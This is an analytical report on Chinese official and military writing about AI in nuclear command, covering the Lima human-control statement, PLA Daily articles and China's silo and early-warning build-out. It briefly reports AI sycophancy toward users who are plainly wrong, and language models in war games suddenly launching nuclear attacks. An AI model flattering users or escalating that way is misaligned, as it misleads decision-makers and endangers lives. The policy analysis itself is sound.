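Party and government statements are more authoritative on policy than the textbooks because they come from people who can commit China, but they contain much less detail about how anything would work. The most explicit statement dates from November 16, 2024, when Xi met US President Joe Biden in Lima. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. The White House's sentence on human control does not mention AI, but the next one calls for developing military AI prudently and responsibly, so the leaders clearly had AI in mind as the alternative to human control.

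The Lima statement connects AI with nuclear command more directly than the 2020 edition, which never discusses the two together. But the statement sets a limit on AI and proposes no use for it. None of the main Party and government texts from 2017 to December 2026 gives AI a task in nuclear command.

### The Party congress reports

The Party's general secretary reports to a national congress every five years, setting goals that the whole state, including the PLA, must pursue. In his October 2017 report, Xi told the armed forces to "speed up development of intelligent military", in the official English translation. The Chinese phrase, *jiakuai junshi zhinenghua fazhan*, means to speed up military intelligentization. It is one item in a long sentence that also covers training, new kinds of forces and joint operations over a shared information network.

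The sentence ends with the aims of managing crises, deterring wars and winning them. The word translated as "deterring" is *ezhi* (to contain or hold back), not *weishe*. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons. It commits the PLA to a faster pace but not to any particular use of AI.

The 2022 report brought the two subjects closer together. In a single sentence, Xi called for "a strong system of strategic deterrence" and, two items later, for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The sentence shows that the leadership wanted both at once, which gives a Rocket Force planner a reason to pursue both, but it does not set out a plan to build intelligent nuclear forces. Each item in the Chinese sentence has its own verb and object, and the item between them is about forces for new domains such as space and computer networks. Strategic deterrence is also broader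 than nuclear deterrence in PLA usage.

The Party's Central Committee put the same two goals close together again in October 2025, in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026. It called for stronger strategic deterrent forces to maintain global strategic balance and stability, and for faster work on unmanned, intelligent forces and ways to counter an opponent's. The word "unmanned" in both texts suggests the same emphasis on drones and other crewless vehicles as in the 2020 edition.

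### The 2019 white paper

The government's defense white papers discuss the nuclear force in more detail than the congress reports. According to the 2015 paper, the force needs better strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid reaction and survivability. This list closely resembles the one in the 2013 edition of the Academy's book (p. 148). AI could help with several of these, but the paper does not suggest that it could.

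AI was part of the official program by July 2019, when the government published *China's National Defense in the New Era*. The paper lists AI first among technologies whose military use is accelerating worldwide, ahead of quantum information, big data and cloud computing. It also says that the PLA has not finished mechanization and urgently needs better informatization. These shortcomings suggest that the government was not about to hand nuclear decisions to computers, although it had reasons to be modest about the PLA in a white paper for foreign readers.

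The white paper also sets the Rocket Force the goals of strengthening nuclear deterrence and counterattack, building up its medium- and long-range precision strike forces, and improving its "strategic counter-balance capability". The Chinese for "counter-balance" is *zhiheng*, apparently the same word translated as "counterweights" in the phrase "asymmetric counterweights" on p. 388 of the 2020 edition. The white paper appeared a year before the textbook and does not connect the term with AI. The University seems to have taken an official goal for the Rocket Force and added intelligent technology as a way of reaching it. This is further evidence that the sentence on p. 388 is not about a launch system.

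### Papers for the United Nations

Chinese diplomats have written more about human control than the Party has, but mostly about weapons in general. In April 2018, they gave UN talks in Geneva a paper that lists five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
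- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and can exceed human expectations.

Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on only such weapons would prohibit very little. Another paper in July 2022 distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which can be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

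The December 2021 paper on regulating military uses of AI comes closest to nuclear questions. It calls on all countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warns of strategic miscalculation and damage to the global strategic balance. It also calls on governments to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

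That last request makes sense for a drone but not for a ballistic missile in flight, which nobody can call back. It was probably not written with nuclear missiles in mind. The Lima statement covers the time before launch, when people can still control a nuclear missile. The UN papers are also proposals for what every country should do. They do not legally bind China, though it would suffer diplomatically if it ignored its own advice.

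### What Xi agreed to in Lima

American officials had wanted such a statement for some time. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024, a State Department official urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. That September, two months before Xi's agreement, China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not endorse its closing document.

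The Lima wording is narrower than the three allies' promise because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work that informs the decision or carries it out. Suppose one program classifies a flash seen by a satellite as a missile launch, a second predicts where the missile will land, and a third lists China's options and recommends one. If Xi then has ten minutes to approve the recommendation and does so, a human has made the decision and China has kept its word. The three allies' wording would also require human involvement in those earlier steps, at least if they were critical to the decision.

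It is less clear how the statement applies to a system that a leader switches on in advance, such as a fully automatic version of the Soviet Union's Perimetr. If a Chinese leader activated one during a crisis, a human would have chosen to turn it on, but before knowing whether an attack would come. Most people would probably not call that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not define "control", so it does not settle whether such a system would be acceptable.

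Some of the Lima statement's value depends on whether it describes what China already does. The 2004 manual and the 2013 edition reserve nuclear use for the top leaders. The Party does not let a missile base launch on its own authority, so it has little reason to give a program that power. If this is right, Xi gave up nothing in Lima, and the statement is more credible because China has no motive to break a rule that suits it. The statement would still be informative, because it extends to machines a principle that the earlier rules applied to leaders and commanders.

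A skeptic would call the two governments' statement on human control a diplomatic gesture, because it set up no inspections or complaint procedure and Biden had only two months left in office. Verification would also be much harder than for missiles, for American promises as well as Chinese ones. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a computer in a bunker displays a recommendation or acts on it. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software either country has, and the owner could change it after they left.

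The Lima statement can describe Chinese policy accurately and still be a gesture, which would matter if Chinese practice changed. The PLA might, for instance, come to fear that an American strike would kill the leadership, and see a benefit in automating retaliation. The statement would make that choice more embarrassing if it became known, but it would give other countries no way to find out. It is therefore fairly good evidence of Chinese policy in 2024 but a weak guarantee for later years.

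A year after Lima, the government's arms control white paper of November 2025 discussed nuclear policy and AI in separate parts, grouping AI with outer space and cyberspace as fields that need international rules. Like the 2013 edition's rule, its sentence on centralized nuclear command is incompatible with software that fires missiles by itself but does not exclude software that advises the Commission.

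### Xi's instructions of July 2026

On July 30, 2026, the Politburo held a study session on modernizing the armed forces, with a lecture by Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. According to the English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi then called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system".

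Xi chairs the Commission, so the PLA has to treat these remarks as guidance. The aim is larger than in 2017, since an entire military system is to become intelligent, but the pace is more cautious. In the two congress reports, the Party told the PLA to speed up, while Xinhua's Chinese readout of the July session uses *zhubu* ("step by step") for building the new system. Xi also asked for rigorous testing under realistic combat conditions. Neither version of the readout mentions nuclear weapons or strategic deterrence.

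Xi reportedly also called for "autonomous control" at the session, but the phrase does not appear in either version. If it came from a translation of something Xi said, the original was probably *zizhu kekong*, a common slogan for technology that China develops and controls without depending on foreign suppliers. The slogan does not refer to machines that act without people.

The Chinese readout puts political loyalty ahead of technology. Xi wanted to ensure that "the gun" always obeys the Party's command, and to supervise major projects more closely as part of the fight against corruption. The English version moves Party leadership toward the end and omits the line about the gun. Foreigners who read only the English could miss how much the leadership worries about who controls the armed forces. Xi was talking about the loyalty of people, but that worry is some reason to expect caution about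 automated launch.

### The Shenzhen meeting

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a regular subject of Xi's meetings with US President Donald Trump. When they met at the White House on September 24, Xi proposed continuing the two countries' dialogue on AI and preventing its misuse, according to Xinhua. The American side announced more concrete plans. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes a channel for AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

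Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xinhua published a Chinese readout the same day. The two leaders also issued a declaration there with Russian President Vladimir Putin, *中俄美元首和平宣言* ("Peace Declaration of the Leaders of China, Russia and the United States"). On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an American account of the Xi–Trump meeting on television, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries in a Reuters report. These texts differ in what they want people to control:

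| Occasion | Account | On human control of AI | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xinhua | Keep human control over AI technology | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xinhua | Ensure that AI always stays under human control | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in AsiaOne | No "major military operation" without a human involved | Nothing explicit |
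| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Three-leader declaration | Nothing | Nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought; talks on reducing nuclear risk |

Bessent's version covers more than the Lima statement because a nuclear strike is only one kind of major military operation. It may also require less, since someone who merely starts or watches a system is "involved", while "control" suggests the power to decide and to stop. Bessent also said, more firmly, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". But these were a treasury secretary's remarks in an interview, and Xinhua's readout of the meeting does not mention military uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

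The Chinese wording is broader still, requiring that all AI stay under human control. That includes AI in a nuclear headquarters, but wording this general could equally be about chatbots or power grids, and it gives Washington little to hold Beijing to. In the published accounts of the two 2026 meetings, Xi neither repeated nor withdrew the Lima commitment. Leaving it out of a later readout does not cancel it, but Lima would be stronger evidence of a settled policy if China had repeated the commitment to Biden's successor.

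According to the Shenzhen readout, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive strategic stability relationship". In nuclear theory, strategic stability usually means that neither side has an incentive to strike first, but the readout uses the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade, drug control and Taiwan. The plan could include nuclear weapons, but the name does not show that it will.

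Votes at the United Nations have not changed China's commitment either. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is a recommendation, so it created no legal duty for China, however its diplomats voted. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers a different resolution, on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In October 2026, the Chinese arms control official Sun Xiaobo urged stronger multilateral arms control and more cooperation on the peaceful use of technology, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). This general appeal is compatible with the Lima statement but adds nothing to it.

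The talks agreed in 2026 could make the commitment more specific. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but the published descriptions of it do not mention nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen declaration, which promises talks with Russia on reducing nuclear risk, does not mention AI. Unless one of the governments puts AI in nuclear command on an agenda, each set of negotiators could reasonably leave the subject to the other.

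## Signed articles, individual books and technical papers

Individual Chinese authors write much more openly about AI in command than the Party or the strategy textbooks do. Some list ways to use it in nuclear early warning, communications and even missile launchers. These articles express only their authors' own views. Most of this literature is about command in general, and one of its most persistent claims is that AI cannot replace a commander.

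### What *PLA Daily* repeats about commanders

For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran Chinese keyword searches on the full texts of more than 145,000 articles that *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim counted the articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

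Over the same period, the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. The claim therefore appeared in about 5 percent of AI articles in 2018 and 6 percent in 2025. *PLA Daily* kept repeating it as enthusiasm for AI grew, but gave it little more emphasis. The keyword count also treats an article that argues the point at length the same as one that mentions a "human in the loop" in passing. Lim offers the numbers only as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue this way.

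The usual argument is about responsibility. According to a 2025 article that Lim cites, only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Better software would not refute this claim, because it does not depend on how well machines perform. The argument still allows a good deal of automation. The newspaper's contributors accept that AI may process sensor data and draft options, and that a commander may delegate limited tasks to a machine while keeping the authority to intervene.

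The Central Military Commission's newspaper publishes more than a hundred such articles a year, and together they are much better evidence of the PLA's position than any single article. Lim treats them as a sign of the institution's commitment, whether or not that commitment is sincere. They show what the PLA wants its troops to read about AI, but not how officers use the software.

*PLA Daily* also prints warnings about the quality of AI advice. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews over 370 of the newspaper's articles. The articles describe large expected advantages in decision-making and battlefield awareness, but acknowledge malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* article described AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the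 users are plainly wrong, as a "severe threat". Leaving the final decision to a general is a poor safeguard if the software endorses whatever the general already believes.

### Lim's case that Xi is testing the claim

In January 2026, the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six people Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim points out that *PLA Daily* was calling experienced commanders irreplaceable just as the PLA was running out of them at the top. Lim attributes this to Xi's distrust of the officers and his hope that AI can make up for their loss.

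The second half of that explanation comes from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who suggested in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders might use AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Their evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), which examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence and targeting among other fields. These requests are good evidence of what military units wanted to buy, but not of why Xi removed anyone.

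The timing weakens Lim's argument because Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, long before these investigations. The PLA would probably be buying such systems even if every general had stayed in office. Lim also found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI, and cites no order that assigns the missing officers' work to software. The idea that Xi is testing the claim is therefore an interpretation of two trends.

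An empty seat on the Central Military Commission leaves more authority with Xi Jinping, not with a computer. In a nuclear crisis, a human would still decide, but with fewer experienced officers nearby to say that a warning looked wrong.

Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and a decision-support program would take in those reports. Some 340 *PLA Daily* articles discuss data quality in connection with AI. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article that connects fear of the purges with the quality of data for military AI. Lim acknowledges that officers may see the connection but be unable to print it. The leadership knows about false reporting, because disciplinary regulations issued at the end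 of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

In a nuclear force, this problem would hardly affect early warning, because radar and satellite readings do not depend on an officer's honesty. It would matter more for a program that listed options for a counterattack, which would also need the units to report how many launchers were ready to fire.

### Algorithmic planning in *China Military Science*

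Two articles in a 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, are more enthusiastic about AI in command. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report on both. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's engineering university, wants the PLA to collect enormous amounts of battlefield data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms should then work out the best plans, and AI should automate decision-making in real time.

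Scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other article. They propose strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and develop plans. *PLA Daily* has published similar ideas for years.

Zhu's call to automate decisions may not contradict the newspaper's claim, although it seems to. The sentence was translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, and a small change in either translation could have turned "assisting" into "automating". "Automation" can also mean little more than computerized staff work, as it does in the 2004 manual. And many real-time decisions are minor, such as which gun should fire at an approaching drone. The summary does not connect any of this with nuclear weapons.

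Zhu, a PLA general, argues that with fairly small investments China could create distinctive means of strategic deterrence and gain a relatively large advantage. The weapons Zhu lists in this passage are high-speed missiles, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. The article covers both AI and strategic deterrence but does not discuss nuclear command.

The PLA had already begun to build the planning part of Zhu's program. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. China unveiled it by early August, about three weeks before InternetUA reported on the journal. The system is not evidence that the PLA has taken the further step of automating decisions.

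### A commander in a laboratory

Engineers can give a machine much more authority in an experiment than an official could in practice. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The program imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws. It holds supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA.

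Chen reports that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces and that the researchers keep the program strictly inside the laboratory. The headline claim that China has built an AI general omits these details, which are the most important. A simulated commander is useful in the laboratory because it can play many games without taking up a real general's time. The experiment shows that PLA researchers can explore machine command even under a firm rule against using it.

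In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) cites other, less dramatic technical papers from China that apply AI to every step of the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. One appeared in the March 2026 issue of *Command Control & Simulation*. Engineers writing for such a journal have to explain how a program could support a decision, but they usually don't discuss who would have the legal authority to make it.

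### Forecasts and imaginings

Rong and Hu (2025), also of the National Defense University's joint operations college, discuss artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with human intelligence) in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, one of the boldest articles to appear in *PLA Daily*. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system.

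Rong and Hu ask whether such an AI would be the "ultimate deterrent". They argue that intelligent weapons lose much of their deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire them, but that giving a machine this authority makes human lives depend on something that has no stake in them. They mention research in which language models playing war games suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position. They also fear that AI could favor the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defense. They conclude that AI must remain under human control.

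The article raises questions about a technology that its authors did not think existed yet. It proposes nothing for the Rocket Force, and its nuclear example is a warning. But it shows that well-placed PLA scholars were thinking about losing control of AI in early 2025, which few would have guessed from official texts.

The 2020 book on intelligentized warfare by Wu Mingxi, a scientist in China's state arms industry, is speculative, as its subtitle indicates: *AI junshi changxiang*, roughly "free imaginings about military AI". A book like this can show what someone close to weapons development considers possible, but a forecast that machines will take over part of a commander's work does not show that the PLA has approved such a change.

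### The fear that American AI will find China's missiles

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons is often about the United States. Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former US officials for an article published in November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his main finding, that Chinese military researchers fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster.

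The speed of image analysis matters because mobile launchers survive by moving. If a launcher moves every two hours and American analysts need three hours to find it in satellite images, it will have left by the time they find it. Software that found it in five minutes would remove that protection, even with the same satellites and attacking missiles.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes" to 90 seconds or less. The 90-second figure is not a goal for China or an estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have to respond to an attack. Faster American decisions would not shorten missile flight times.

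Stanciuc does not explain how the two researchers reached their estimate. The estimate implies very limited human control, since a president with 90 seconds could do little more than accept or reject a program's recommendation. Chinese planners who believed it might conclude that they had to decide faster too, but that conclusion is not in the quoted sentence.

A hundred studies is a large number for a newspaper review, but a journalist selected them rather than sampling at random, and Stanciuc does not say how many express the fear. Other evidence supports the finding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the *Times* that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing, and Yuan describes Chinese concern that AI-assisted American surveillance could expose launchers on land and at sea.

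China could react in many ways that do not involve AI in command, such as building more missiles or hiding them better. According to Stanciuc, it is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defenses.

### What individual authors propose for nuclear command

When Kania examined AI in Chinese nuclear command in 2019, most uses were still possibilities, mainly in early warning, decision support and targeting. Kania thought China might be more open to new technology than other nuclear powers because it had fewer old systems to replace. At an air show in 2018, the state-owned company CETC displayed radar and satellite warning systems that it said would share data in real time and support "strategic counterattacks". But Kania found little technical information beyond the advertising, which is mainly evidence of what CETC hoped to sell.

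Later authors were more specific. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, collected and translated passages from Chinese publications for the European Leadership Network, a non-governmental organization. The passages suggest uses for AI at nearly every stage of nuclear command, and other passages identify dangers at the same stages:

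| Task | Suggested use of AI | Danger or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Compare data from many sources to recognize a nuclear attack sooner | False alarms that people struggle to stop |
| Watching the enemy's forces | Predict where an opponent may deploy nuclear weapons | Disguised launchers and deliberately corrupted training data |
| Advising commanders | Analyze the situation and assist decisions | Instructions the program cannot explain, and less time to think |
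| Communications | Networks that repair themselves and resist cyberattack | Attackers who use the same technology to deceive or disrupt the system |
| Launching | Launchers with more autonomy | Reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's own distrust |

The last row comes closest to giving a machine a part in firing nuclear weapons. According to one passage, such launchers are technically achievable and would enhance the "autonomous strike capability of nuclear weapons". This could refer to a vehicle that drives to its site and prepares the missile by itself after a human order, or to one that decides when to fire. The passage does not make clear which is meant, although only the second would violate the rule that the top leaders must order every launch.

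Many of the passages survey what AI could do for any nuclear power. Two PLA analysts, for example, took their list of nuclear uses from a 2019 article by James Johnson in the English-language *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Another author wrote that the main nuclear powers had not yet explicitly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems.

One sentence in Yuan's 2026 paper could easily be misread as saying that China already uses deep learning in its nuclear command. It says that command systems increasingly rely on deep learning and on expert systems, which are programs that imitate human experts, and it comes soon after a passage on the modernization of China's nuclear command. One author in the 2023 collection writes nearly the same sentence, but about the command systems "of nuclear powers", words that Yuan's paper leaves out. Just before the sentence, Yuan says that public information on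 AI in China's nuclear forces is "hard to come by".

Su and Yuan found a near-consensus among the policy experts, academics and PLA officers they read that AI should remain an assistant in strategic command, with humans making the final decision even if the technology advances rapidly. Yuan reported in 2026 that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI. They worry about errors nobody can explain, hurried misjudgments, escalation caused by compromised data, and autonomous weapons in general. The two works share an author, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first, but the *PLA Daily* articles support the same conclusion.

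Some of this caution is practical. The Chinese experts in Bresnick's 2024 study doubted that the PLA could keep its communications working in an intense war, and they worried about its testing standards. An officer with ambitions for military AI may still oppose using an inadequately tested program in a nuclear command post.

Chinese authors disagree about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Some expect better information to reduce the risk of surprise. Others expect the side with better AI to become able to disarm its opponent, which would tempt the weaker side to strike first. Yuan nevertheless finds them generally confident that strategic stability will hold, because nuclear powers harden, hide and duplicate their forces. Yuan describes a calmer mood than Stanciuc does. The literature is large enough that a reviewer could form either impression, depending on which articles they select.

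There is more agreement about crises. Yuan notes that neither side could easily work out why the other's AI had made a particular decision. In September 2026, experts from both countries said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts wanted both governments to prepare for such a case.

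### Grading four claims

All four of the following claims come from people in the PLA or from its newspaper, but they deserve very different weight:

| Claim | Author | Outlet | Adopted by an institution? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human commander can bear responsibility for war | A contributor whom Lim does not name | *PLA Daily*, 2025 | Yes, in general terms | Recommends |
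| AI should automate decisions in real time | Zhu Xiaoqian, major general and head of a PLA university | *China Military Science*, 2026 | Planning aids exist; no sign of automated decisions | Recommends |
| AI can improve nuclear command and make missile delivery more autonomous | Two PLA analysts | A Chinese publication quoted by Su and Yuan | No sign of it | Describes possible uses |
| The United States could cut its nuclear decision time to 90 seconds | Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science | A study in the *New York Times* review | No sign of it | Predicts |

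The first claim gets the highest grade, even though its author is the least known, because *PLA Daily* repeats it often. The government's 2025 arms control white paper, as quoted by Yuan, also calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" for military uses of AI. A reader can fairly call the claim the PLA's public position.

Zhu has the highest rank of the four, but runs a university, not an operational headquarters. The article is good evidence that a senior technical officer wants more automation and can say so in a leading journal, but it is not enough to conclude that the PLA plans to automate command decisions.

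The third claim is the only one about using AI in nuclear command, and it would make the most alarming headline. It gets a low grade as evidence of Chinese plans because the two analysts were following a foreign article on what the technology might do. They may have hoped that China would use AI this way, but the quoted passage does not recommend it.

The fourth claim is the work of two researchers, whereas the 2013 edition is the work of the Academy as an institution. Their estimate is some evidence of Chinese fears. It is evidence of how fast an American president could decide only to the extent that its method is sound, and it is almost no evidence of how China would command its own weapons.

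### Articles that anticipate doctrine

A low grade may be temporary, because PLA institutions sometimes adopt ideas that first appeared in articles. *China's Command Revolution*, a Harvard dissertation, argues that new Chinese command concepts develop in much this way, as strategists, officers and scientists work out ideas about technology and future war in response to guidance from the leadership. On this account, an article may give the leaders an idea or elaborate one they already have.

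*PLA Daily* wrote about an intelligentized military revolution in January 2016, 21 months before Xi adopted the term. In March 2026, according to Guo Yuandan (2026) of the *Global Times*, a military spokesman included intelligentization among the priorities for defense spending for the first time. The 2016 article was an early guide to the general direction of a national program, but not to its pace. Ten years after it appeared, a Chinese military expert told Guo that intelligentization had only just begun.

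Rong and Hu's article had better credentials than most, since it filled a page of *PLA Daily* and Xi had personally signed an order honoring Hu for earlier work. But its English translator found no visible follow-up to its ideas about uncontrollable AI and the collapse of deterrence. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned instead to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nearly two years have passed, slightly longer than the leadership took to adopt "intelligentization". The ideas could still return, but Hu's rank and the article's prominence have not been enough to make them doctrine.

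Cases like the 2016 article also look more impressive in hindsight than they should. *PLA Daily* alone now publishes about 2,500 articles a year that mention AI or related subjects, so a researcher who starts from an official policy and searches backward will usually find somebody who proposed it early. At the time, that article would have been hard to pick out from the many whose proposals were never adopted. The suggestion of more autonomous nuclear launchers is now equally hard to assess. It would deserve a higher grade if other PLA authors began to recommend it for China's own forces, and a much higher one if the University put it in a textbook.

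## How the texts compare with the forces China has built

Comparing PLA texts with what the PLA has since built is one way to judge how well they predict policy. The 2013 and 2020 editions called for early warning, faster response, higher alert, mobile missiles and ways to penetrate missile defenses. By late 2026 China had made progress on all of these. The books hinted much less clearly at the two largest changes, about 320 new missile silos and an arsenal that has more than doubled since 2019.

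The evidence about China's forces varies in quality. Anyone can buy satellite images of silos, radar stations and the garages that house mobile launchers. The US Defense Department's annual reports also draw on secret intelligence that readers cannot check. Nobody outside China can count its warheads, so analysts estimate the total mainly from the number of launchers and how many warheads each might carry.

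### Early warning and response time

China has built the early-warning system that the 2013 edition called for (p. 148). Pentagon reports cited in *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) credited China with at least one early-warning satellite in 2019 and at least three by 2022. China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, according to the December 2025 Pentagon report quoted in *World’s Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025). China describes the satellites as tests of communications technology. It also has at least seven large ground-based warning radars at six sites.

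China began building the radars in 2009, four years before the 2013 edition called for them, so that passage partly described a program already under way.

According to the Pentagon, the satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. If the missile took half an hour to arrive from the United States, that would leave more than 25 minutes. Radar confirmation would come much later. The radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometers, according to Chinese reports, and a warhead moving at seven kilometers a second covers that distance in under ten minutes. Leaders who waited for both satellite and radar evidence might therefore have less than ten minutes to decide, at least if the target was near the radar.

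There is also some evidence of faster launches. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, which the Pentagon took as a sign that the PLA could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes". Gorgoń describes a brigade that, presumably in an exercise, fired its missile and dispersed its equipment one minute before the enemy's warheads were due. The PLA has an obvious reason to publicize such successes.

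Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has what it needs for a rudimentary version of launch on warning: sensors, missiles that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process a warning and send an order. But they do not think the PLA has shifted to that posture yet. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably adopting it.

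### Alert

Richter and Tom (2026) write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that the 2020 edition treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for developing the nuclear force (p. 383). Only part of the force seems to meet that standard. In 2024 the Pentagon said some Rocket Force units were at heightened readiness, while the others kept their warheads and missiles apart.

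That year the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 24 warheads on missiles, roughly 5 percent of its stockpile. A comparable but very uncertain estimate for January 2026 is about 34, or between 5 and 6 percent. In June 2026 SIPRI thought that deployment might be increasing (Choi 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). Satellite images cannot show whether a missile in a silo or canister carries a nuclear warhead.

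The 2020 textbook, read literally, overstates how ready the force was. The 2004 campaign manual describes warheads stored in a mountain and reflects none of the later change in readiness.

### Silos and mobile launchers

The books were most misleading about silos. The 2013 edition gave priority to launchers that could move and fire quickly, and China built more of these. It now has roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, including about 28 for the DF-41, an estimate based on the number of garages at its bases. But in 2021 non-governmental analysts studying satellite images found three silo fields with space for up to 320 missiles. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) adds that China is more than doubling its silos for the older, liquid-fueled DF-5, to about 50. China may end up with nearly three silos for every mobile intercontinental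 launcher.

In hindsight, the silos fit the 2013 edition better. An enemy knows where they are, so their missiles can survive a large attack only if they are launched before it arrives or if there are more silos than the enemy can destroy. Launching on warning gets the missiles out in time, and hundreds of silos give the enemy too many targets even if many are empty, because it cannot be sure which ones to ignore.

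The strategists Kulacki interviewed saw expanding China's nuclear force and putting it on alert as alternatives. China has expanded its force while also moving toward higher alert, a combination that even well-informed Chinese sources did not predict.

It is also unclear how many of the silos work. The Pentagon's 2025 report says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, or about a third, and *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) gives the same share. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the silo fields by satellite and had not found enough evidence to confirm this by January 2026. The Pentagon may have based its estimate on spies or intercepted communications. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) mentions a reported US intelligence assessment that some silo lids did not work properly and that some missiles may have contained water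 instead of fuel. The Pentagon has since confirmed the faulty lids and blamed corruption.

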